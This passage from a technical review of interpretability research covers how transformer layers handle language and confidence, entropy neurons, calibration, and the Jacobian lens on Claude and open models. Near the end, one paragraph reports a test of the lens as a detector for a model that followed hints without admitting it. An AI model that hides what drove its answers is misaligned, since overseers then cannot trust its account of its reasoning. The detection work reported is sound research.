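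- Copying at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- At layers 12 to 16, it gave "limone", Italian for "lemon".
- At later layers, it gave "libro", Italian for "book".

The residual stream therefore already contained the output language by layer 12, and the concept arrived a few layers later. In the logit lens experiments, English words become more probable around the middle of the same model, on the same kind of prompt. So when the lens shows "flower", the stream probably already specifies Chinese as the output language. The upper layers only need to combine the language and the concept into a word, which is neither sharpening an existing prediction nor finding a new answer.

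Dumas and colleagues then tested whether a concept has a separate representation in each language. They replaced the internal states at the word to be translated with an average of the states for another concept, taken from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own representation, mixing five of them should disrupt the translation, but the probability of the correct Chinese word went up, as it did in several other models. This is strong evidence for a shared representation, but it doesn't show that the representation is neutral, because averaging preserves whatever the five languages have in common, which could include a bias towards English.

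Training a model without English avoids this problem. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on mixtures of five languages that were 20% to 90% English, and one on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They used cross-layer transcoders, as in the Dallas example, and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. In every model, including the one trained without English, features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language.

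A shared middle stage therefore does not require a dominant language, although the result may not hold for larger models than the small ones tested. Harrasse and colleagues could also replace the output language with another by changing a small set of features in the final layers. Anthropic reports a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

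Whole sentences are harder to interpret. Qian and Scherrer used sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, copying the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of information transferred and that layer's relative depth.

| Model | Output switches to English | Sentence content transfers | Output switches between related languages |
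|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 (47%) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

In Gemma, the switch to English worked equally well with a state copied from an unrelated sentence, so it didn't depend on the content. Qian and Scherrer describe it as a default English signal that appears before the content, with the final language following much later. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the early switch shows that an instruction to write in English takes effect by mid-depth, not that a prompt asking for Swedish passes through an English stage.

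The late figures in the last column are also uncertain, because few outputs switched. In Gemma, at most 12% switched between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and at most 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. But in the experiment with "libro", the switch to Italian was clear from layer 12 of 32. One likely reason for the difference is that Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer. When a model writes a whole sentence, every later token can attend to the unaltered prompt, which still names the original language.

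Further training can change which language appears and how early. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages (2026)* applied the logit lens to the first token of models' written reasoning about English science questions. Qwen 3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted for Japanese. Those two followed similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. The method can't distinguish Japanese tokens from Chinese ones because the languages share many characters, and the paper presents the results as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

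## How the last layers raise or lower confidence

In the translation experiments, the last layers replaced an English word with a Chinese one, but they can also keep the top token and change only its probability. In the family stories with which Curth and colleagues varied the number of reasoning steps, entropy usually fell and then rose again. It should have kept falling until the end if the last layers mainly amplified an earlier prediction.

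### The late dip in the family stories

The logit lens gave family words high probability from about two thirds of the way up the layers, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. Entropy fell over the next layers. In the last layers of almost all the models, the family words lost probability and entropy rose. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but they didn't test this.

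The most striking case was Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. On the ten-hop stories, the lens's top token was correct up to 50% of the time in the middle layers, but only 10% of the time at the last layer. There, the top token was often a blank, "\_\_\_", especially on longer stories. In these cases, the later layers re-ranked the tokens, putting the blank above the family word.

The researchers think the prompt format may be partly to blame. Post-training had adapted the model to certain formats, but they gave it plain text that stopped just before the answer. Such text could easily come from a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so the last layers may have been predicting how that kind of text continues, while the middle layers had the answer to the puzzle. The drop shows that late layers can override a correct answer, but it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in normal use.

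### Entropy neurons

Researchers understand fairly well one way that the last layers lower confidence. A few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that increasing the value of one such "entropy neuron" spread out the output distribution. The effect resembled raising the temperature, a number by which users can divide all the logits before sampling.

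Stolfo and colleagues worked out how entropy neurons change the model's confidence. GPT-2 Small's unembedding barely responds to about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number.

Suppose the stream consists only of a visible part of length 3, which gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds a hidden part of length 4 at right angles to it. As in the earlier example with these lengths, normalisation leaves the visible part three fifths as long as it would be without the hidden part, and the logits shrink by the same factor.

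| | Length before normalisation | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible part only | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| With hidden part | 5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.72, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.75 |

The order of the predictions stays the same, so the only effect is to flatten the distribution. The geometry may also explain why the weights are large even though weight decay normally discourages this in training, since a hidden part of length 1 would shrink the logits by only 5%.

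A neuron that cancels some of a hidden part already in the stream would reduce the divisor and make the model more confident. *Universal Neurons* found an "anti-entropy" neuron with this effect. It also noted cases where increasing an entropy neuron's value lowered entropy, which could happen if the neuron's output cancelled some of the hidden part.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. Fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They got broadly consistent results in Llama 2 7B, Phi-2, Pythia and Gemma, though the effects varied between models.

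Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism in their versions of GPT-2 without normalisation. The divisor in these models is constant, so a longer residual stream vector doesn't shrink the logits. Replacing the values of GPT-2 Medium's three strongest entropy neurons with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalisation. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although the effect was also smaller in a control model that they retrained with normalisation intact.

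The version without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons alone cannot explain a change this large. Other parts of the model may also have become worse at representing uncertainty once their inputs varied more in size.

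### When entropy neurons act

Stolfo and colleagues tested these neurons on repeated text by giving GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model became much more confident during the second copy, since it could predict each token by looking back at the first. The values of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. When the researchers stopped the strongest one from rising above its average value in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

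The signal comes from much lower in the network. The researchers forced three induction heads in layers 5 and 6 to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches them off. The neuron's average value in the second copy then fell almost to its level in the first. So middle layers detect the repetition, and the last layer lowers the resulting confidence.

On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron became active and reduced the loss.

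Entropy neurons sometimes change a model's answer as well as its confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that made a false statement and then repeated its opening, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 answered "English". When the researchers set 12 entropy neurons to their average values, it answered "Japanese", copying the false statement.

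Such switches were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had given neither the copied answer nor the one it had learned, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% when the researchers did the same to random sets of neurons. Where the model had given the learned answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The highest rate they report for any model was 6.2%, in Llama 3 8B.

Rescaling the residual stream can't change the top token in a Llama model, because its normalisation adds no offset afterwards. These switches must therefore come from the part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons also had smaller output weights than most, unlike GPT-2's entropy neurons. Tighidet and colleagues selected them only for their small direct effect on the logits and for writing into directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so they may be a somewhat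 different kind of neuron.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is unsure what comes next, it can rely on how common each token is in general text. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its output came to the overall token frequencies in its training text, which they could count because the text is public.

They also found neurons in the last layer that control this. A *token-frequency neuron* changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

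new logit(w) = old logit(w) + c × log frequency(w)

Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "Warsaw" and c is 0.1. The neuron then doubles the probability of "the" relative to that of "Warsaw". If "the" started at 0.2 and "Warsaw" at 0.3, "the" would become the more likely of the two. So this adjustment can easily re-rank tokens, unlike an entropy neuron's rescaling.

To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's value with its average but kept the logits' component along the frequency direction fixed. For five selected neurons, the replacement changed the loss much less than it did when that component could vary, so much of their effect on the loss depended on token frequency.

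One of the five neurons lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Surprisingly, increasing its activation brought the output closer to the token frequencies and raised entropy. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their actual frequency. If a token makes up 5% of text and the model gives it an average probability of 8%, lowering its logit brings the output closer to the true frequency.

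### Factual answers in the final layer

Lv, Chen and Zhang found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) that the last layer often makes correct answers less likely. They used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". In GPT-2 Small, the correct capital overtook the country's name at layer 10, but both lost probability before the output.

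The fall in the answer's probability changes the interpretation of the "saturation" stage, in which the top token no longer changes. Merullo and colleagues described this stage in GPT-2 Medium, but Lv and colleagues point out that the earlier study tracked the answer's rank and so missed the fall. Lv and colleagues also saw a smaller fall when the prompt included worked examples.

Lv and colleagues attribute the fall to two causes. Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small's last layer attend mainly to the first token, and some of them write common tokens such as "and" and "the" into the residual stream. The last MLP then adds a vector that points away from the answer. To estimate this vector, they fitted the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and used the constant.

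To test both causes, they first prevented the last layer's heads from attending to other positions, then also subtracted the constant vector. The table shows the probability of the correct capital.

| Intervention | After last attention part | After last MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| Heads attend only to their own position | 31.7% | 15.5% |
| Constant vector also subtracted | 31.7% | 25.9% |

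Both parts of the last layer therefore lower the answer's probability. The copy-suppression heads contributed little to this drop, because on these prompts they mostly suppressed the country's name.

Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism because they think it protects the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong. The interventions don't test that purpose, since they show only that correct answers lose probability, and the mechanism would help only if it also reduced confidence in wrong answers. The model may also have good reason to spread its prediction, because "the capital of France is" can continue in many ways, such as with "not" or "located". Worked examples make it clearer that a city name should come next, which might be why the probability falls less when the prompt includes them. As with the blank in Phi-4-Reasoning, uncertainty about the format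 can be mistaken for uncertainty about the fact.

The explanation of the MLP's role is also less certain than the result of the intervention. Lv and colleagues projected the constant vector onto the plane containing the answer and a frequency-weighted average token, then compared it with the direction from the answer towards that average. The cosine similarity was 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large, but a random direction in a plane would score at least 0.661 about 27% of the time. The researchers call their hypothesis "anecdotal" because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

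Larger models differ in part from smaller ones. In Llama 2 7B, the last layer's attention heads promoted the correct answer, but the MLP still suppressed it. The base model gave the correct capital a final probability of 29.1%, and the chat version gave it 76.6%. The researchers suggest that chat training may weaken the suppression because people prefer direct answers.

### Calibration from layer to layer

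To find out whether late layers improve confidence, researchers need to compare it with accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and takes

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, that group's gap is 0.2.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured the calibration of logit lens predictions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then partly fell back over the last three layers. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed similar patterns. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, which made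 it harder to separate better calibration from better answers.

The unembedding isn't fitted to layer 28's output, so the model may not have been overconfident at that layer. Some of the apparent correction may just be the residual stream reaching the form that the unembedding was trained to decode.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a cause by averaging the directions in which the last three layers of Phi-2 moved the stream, then adding a small amount of this average to the stream. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on subjects they hadn't used to find the direction, but it didn't work on Mistral or Llama 2. The Phi-2 result is a little circular, because adding the last layers' average movement to an earlier state makes it more like a later one.

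In another test, they removed the smallest 5–15% of the unembedding's components, which include the directions that entropy neurons use. Calibration error went up at some layers and down at others. Changing the unembedding leaves the residual stream's length the same, so the normalisation still shrinks the logits. Entropy neurons work mainly through this shrinking, so the mixed results are not good evidence against them.

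The late correction can also fail. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* found a similar rise and fall in calibration error when three models judged whether news articles were real or fake. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B finished with 87% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.016. The researchers then tested rewritten versions, in which a language model had put fake articles in the style of reputable newspapers and real ones in the style of tabloids. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 37%, below chance, but confidence stayed near 95% through the upper layers.

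So the last layers may correct confidence on ordinary articles by applying an adjustment that suits familiar text, though the study didn't intervene on any layers to test this. They don't seem to be checking whether a particular answer is right. Neutral or objective rewrites of the articles did little damage to calibration, while sensational and emotional rewrites did a lot.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* offers some support for the idea of a general adjustment. Using the tuned lens on five models and 12 datasets, it found that the probability of the model's final prediction changed across the layers in much the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain. However, the tuned lens can predict the output from earlier layers, which might hide differences in when each prediction forms.

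Post-training also changes calibration. *DiCal* (2026) traces overconfidence in post-trained models to changes in both their intermediate predictions and final outputs. It corrects this with a single learned temperature, which rescales all the logits by the same factor, much as an entropy neuron does. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) studied a model that states its confidence in words or digits. Training it to be better calibrated seemed mainly to change how the late layers turned an existing internal signal into a stated confidence.

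### Late flattening and late sharpening

Much of the conflict with earlier evidence of sharpening comes from different definitions of "late". *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites the Llama 2 translation study for the claim that entropy drops sharply in later layers, but in the 80-layer model, most of that drop came about halfway up. In the family stories, too, entropy fell for several layers before it rose. A model can therefore sharpen its prediction through much of its upper half and still flatten it slightly at the end. This may also be why repeating a block of five later layers lowered entropy, since such a block can include sharpening layers in addition to the last layer.

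The measured change in entropy also depends on the prompts. Fu and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with depth in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Curth and colleagues tested both models, among others, and saw entropy rise in the last layers of almost all the models they studied. An average over ordinary text could easily hide such a rise. If one token in ten gained 1 nat of entropy in the last layers and the other nine each lost 0.2 nats, average entropy would still fall by 0.08 nats.

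The studies also measure different things. Lv and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer, which can fall while the distribution gets sharper. Suppose the answer goes from 0.5 to 0.1 while a blank token goes from 0.3 to 0.8 and a third token from 0.2 to 0.1. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64 nats, even though the right answer is no longer the most likely token.

Intervention experiments provide evidence for the rescaling by entropy neurons, the effect of token-frequency neurons, and the suppression of capitals in GPT-2 Small's last layer. The cause of the dip in the family stories is still untested. Removing each model's entropy neurons while it processes those stories would show whether the neurons cause the rise in entropy. Giving Phi-4-Reasoning its usual chat format would show whether the blank still overtakes the answer.

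## The Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Geva and colleagues decoded GPT-2's vector at "Iron Man" with the logit lens, they found "Marvel" and "Stark". These words were poor guesses at the next word, but they were facts that later positions could use. The Jacobian lens is designed to find this kind of content. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens in July 2026 and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's middle layers, the top words in the readout often appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

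### From derivatives to words

Suppose the residual stream at layer l and position t changes by a tiny amount. The final residual stream will then change too, both at that position and at later ones. For small enough changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the middle vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix on a thousand passages of 128 tokens, resembling the text used in pretraining, and took the average:

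J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens uses this one matrix in place of all the layers after l:

JacobianLens(h(l)) = softmax( Unembed( Norm( J(l) h(l) ) ) )

On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens computes derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction.

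A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word with how the vector is used in that prompt. Averaging over many passages leaves mostly the general tendency. If "spider" ranks high for a vector, that vector would, in an average context, make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, stresses that a high rank doesn't mean the model is writing the word.

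The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity matrix, as if the later layers didn't respond to h(l). The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but fits it to the model's final predictions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains that derivatives are less likely than a fitted matrix to produce the answer before the model has computed it, because a tiny change to h(l) usually isn't enough to trigger the later nonlinear steps that would turn one concept into another.

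For example, suppose the stream contains an amount x of "Mars", which is 1 in texts about Mars and 0 elsewhere. A later MLP adds one unit of "red" whenever x is above 0.5. "Red" then always accompanies "Mars" in the final layer, so a fitted matrix will turn "Mars" into "red". But the derivative of "red" with respect to x is zero at both 0 and 1, so the Jacobian lens shows only "Mars". If the MLP instead added x units of "red", the derivative would be 1, and the Jacobian lens would also show "red" too early.

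On the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered more of them than either of the other lenses, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. However, its KL divergence from the model's final output was the highest of the three through most of the network. It is therefore a poor tool for measuring when the next-token prediction settles, which was the aim of most earlier lens studies.

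According to the review, most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. Versions that used only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens.

### Three regions

The paper labels layers by percentage of depth. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so L38 is 38% of the way up the model. The layer numbers in the earlier Mars example, 38 and 58, are also percentages. Neighbouring samples are about four percentage points apart, so no boundary in the results can be more precise than that.

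At each layer, the lens gives every vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. The researchers compared layers by checking whether these directions were arranged similarly relative to one another. The layers fell into three blocks by depth, which the researchers call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small store that many brain systems can read. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison, but the division into blocks doesn't depend on it.

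Four measures change at roughly the same depths.

| Measure | Before L38 | L38 to L92 | After L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the lens's top tokens and the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis (how far a few tokens stand out from the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
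| Share of the stream's dimensions that the tokens' directions fill | Small | Large | Rises further |

Persistence is the most relevant of these to what the upper layers do. The next token usually differs between adjacent positions, so a readout that mainly predicted it would change too. In the middle region, the same word tends to remain top-ranked for several positions, as a topic would.

However, all four measures come from the lens, so if the averaged Jacobian works badly at low layers, the readouts there would look empty whatever the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper.

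### Blending two countries

One experiment tests the lower boundary without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with a blend of two country names, made by mixing their embeddings:

blend = α × embedding of A + (1 − α) × embedding of B

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the residual stream lay on the line between its state for pure B and its state for pure A. Written as a projection, this is

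share of A = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about L38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some threshold. At the most ambiguous blend for each pair, where the average response favoured neither country, most individual sentences gave a share near 0.5 in the early layers. By the middle of the workspace region, most gave a share near 0 or 1, with some sentences favouring one country and some the other.

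This is the best evidence that the model itself changes somewhere near L38. But the change is spread over several layers, and L38 looks more like the end of a transition than a boundary. The range of α in which the share went from 10% to 90% narrowed mostly between L21 and L42. The lens also recovered the country below L38 when the input was unambiguous, so the early region is at least partly readable.

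Here the middle layers amplify a slight lead for one meaning of a word in the prompt into a nearly complete choice. This amplification happens in the lower half of the network and does not apply to the next token.

### Words that never reach the output

Sonnet 4.5 counted to five when asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply". In the middle layers, the lens showed "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" among the top-ranked tokens, along with "halfway" and "done", which track the progress of the count. None of these was the token the model wrote next. The readout switched to that token in the last few layers.

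A second experiment separates the two kinds of content more clearly. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the lens at "ook", a piece of "crookedly". In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" was the top token over a range of layers. In the final layers, it showed "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly" again.

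The target word almost never ranked first without such an instruction. But mentioning the topic in the prompt, without asking the model to concentrate on it, worked nearly as well as the full instruction. The middle layers therefore seem to pick up relevant concepts fairly freely, so finding a concept there is weak evidence that the model needs it for the text it is writing.

### Whether the model uses these words

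The researchers tested whether the words affect the model's answer by swapping one for another. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the residual stream contained, then swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

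In 50 two-step factual prompts, this kind of swap put the new answer first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by about 17 percentage points of depth. This suggests that the swap wasn't simply changing the answer directly, as it could if the "spider" direction might already contain some "8". The review found this convincing, although in its own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

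The intermediate concept affects the answer mainly through a small part of the stream. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept. They then split this vector into a part made from a few of the lens's directions, which had roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of cases. So the remainder seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back in the form that the lens detects.

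Some of the words the lens shows are ones the model plans to write later. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" in the middle layers, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the choice of "coming" or "morning" depended on a word the middle layers had specified several tokens early.

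For much ordinary text, though, these words matter little. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a wide range of layers, sparing any token among the model's top ten predictions. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but most next-token predictions on ordinary documents changed far less, and multiple-choice answers and judgements of sentiment barely changed. In another test, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

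### The change near the top

A count of re-rankings would include the change in top token from "orange" to "edly", even though the final layers weren't correcting an earlier prediction. The model was never about to output "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". The readout changed from one kind of content to another, much as "Poland" in GPT-2 Medium was the input to a lookup and not a first guess at the capital.

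This complicates any study that counts how often the upper layers overturn an intermediate prediction, because some of the overturned tokens may never have been predictions. The logit lens has this problem because in the upper layers it shows many of the same intermediate words as the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens mostly hides those words, so the counts by Gupta and colleagues are probably less affected, but they would also leave out any switch that really took place.

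The Jacobian lens results don't rule out a draft of the next token before the final layers. The lens averages over later positions, so it favours words that could come up at any time over words that fit only the next slot. Even so, its match with the next token rises slowly through the middle region, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the next token sometimes appears there. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens could give "red" from L38 onwards, so information pointing to the answer was already available, even if the model hadn't yet computed it.

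An early prediction could also form where the lens doesn't detect it. At a typical position, about 25 of the lens's directions are active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions would. If a prediction of "edly" builds up in the other 90%, the last layers could be amplifying it while the lens shows "orange".

Two further experiments suggest that the words the lens finds in the middle region are at least partly separate from the model's prediction of the next token. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues identified 1% of the attention heads in that region that seemed to specialise in copying the lens's directions between positions. When they switched these heads off, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. But the model's top next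 token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

The second shows that one word can play different roles at different depths. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied "France" without naming it. The researchers asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and repeated this with 63 such items. Removing the implied concept's direction between L75 and L92 made the model less likely to say the concept under both instructions. Removing it between L38 and L54 hardly affected naming, but made the model say the concept about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. "France" seems to mark what the sentence is about lower in the middle region, and to act more like a word to be written higher up. Part of this change therefore happens well before L92.

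### Comparison with Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens use. The results on Claude seem to contradict this, because intermediate results keep appearing in the second half. The clearest example is from Opus 4.5, on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The lens showed none of the relevant numbers in the first third of the network. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank at around L71, and 42 did so about eight percentage points of depth later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the same depths with activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens.

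Llama, by contrast, seemed to handle a whole sum in parallel. Neither finding refutes the other, because the models are different and the Opus result is a detailed look at one type of calculation.

The measures differ too. The steps from 21 to 42 to 49 all appear at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, so a test of effects on later tokens would barely detect them. Anthropic also chose prompts that need a hidden intermediate step, unlike most of the text in the Llama experiments. On ordinary documents, removing the lens's strongest directions had little effect on most predictions, roughly as you would expect from the Llama results.

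Both studies suggest that layers contribute less to later tokens past a certain depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the heads that copy lens directions between positions are concentrated in the first half of the middle region, which ends at about L65. Past that depth, less of this content seems to move to later tokens. Llama's layers likewise lose most of their influence on later tokens after the midpoint. But the arithmetic example shows that a layer that no longer contributes to later tokens can still compute something new for the current one, since "refinement" is a poor description of getting from 42 to 49.

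### What the lens can't show

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" appears at best as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's states at the ends of short passages written so that the word would come next. The template lens found long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer too early.

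The readout is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them correctly. At some positions the top tokens made no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens.

The early region remains the hardest to interpret. In the first third of the network, the lens's directions occupy a small part of the residual stream, so the lens could miss content stored elsewhere. The averaged Jacobian also approximates the most layers there, which makes its linear approximation least trustworthy. Lad and colleagues found evidence in other models that early layers join word pieces into words. This process may produce little that a single vocabulary token could name, in which case a blank readout would be correct. The upper boundary is uncertain for a different reason. Gurnee and colleagues placed it by inspecting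 their measurements and have no independent definition of what makes a representation "workspace" or "motor".

### Tests on open models

In the failed replication on GPT-2, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of the original 30 made little difference. But the test scored each lens on how highly it ranked the model's own next token, which the Jacobian lens also does badly on Sonnet 4.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the lens can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

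The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This is harder to explain away, because its use of later positions ought to have helped there. In GPT-2 Medium, its disadvantage was larger for the more distant tokens. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a correction to improve. Leaving the first 32 positions of each passage out of the fitting improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in the early layers by a factor of about 20, though it still did worse than the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference.

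Larger open models have given better results. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, then showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is a single prompt, but as in Claude, the subject of the question appeared several layers before the answer.

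The review reports a broader replication on the 64-layer Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on just 25 passages. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on as few as ten passages beat the other two lenses. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase, and some of these appeared unexpectedly in the lens's output. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". When extra text made the genre clear, the "what does it mean" tokens were less common and the genre appeared earlier.

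Subtracting their directions from the residual stream made Qwen worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. The reviewers call this preliminary, since steering can also cause general damage to a model. If the result holds up, the middle layers contain words for what the model is doing with a text as well as words for what the text is about. The words for what the model is doing are even less like drafts of the next token.

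It is still unclear how far to trust a surprising word in the readout. According to the review, false positives should be expected, and the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In a comment on the review, a reader describes testing a published lens for Qwen 2.5 7B on a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, where 0.5 is chance, and a simple word-count method scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens stayed close to chance on control texts with no hidden hint, so it didn't produce a false signal in this test.

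More such tests should follow, because the lens takes little compute to fit and fitted versions are already available. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides them for eight models, along with a variant that calculates the derivatives differently. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the interpretability tool site Neuronpedia, announced a revised version of the lens called J++ in October 2026.

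## Acting on intermediate predictions: early exit and layer contrast

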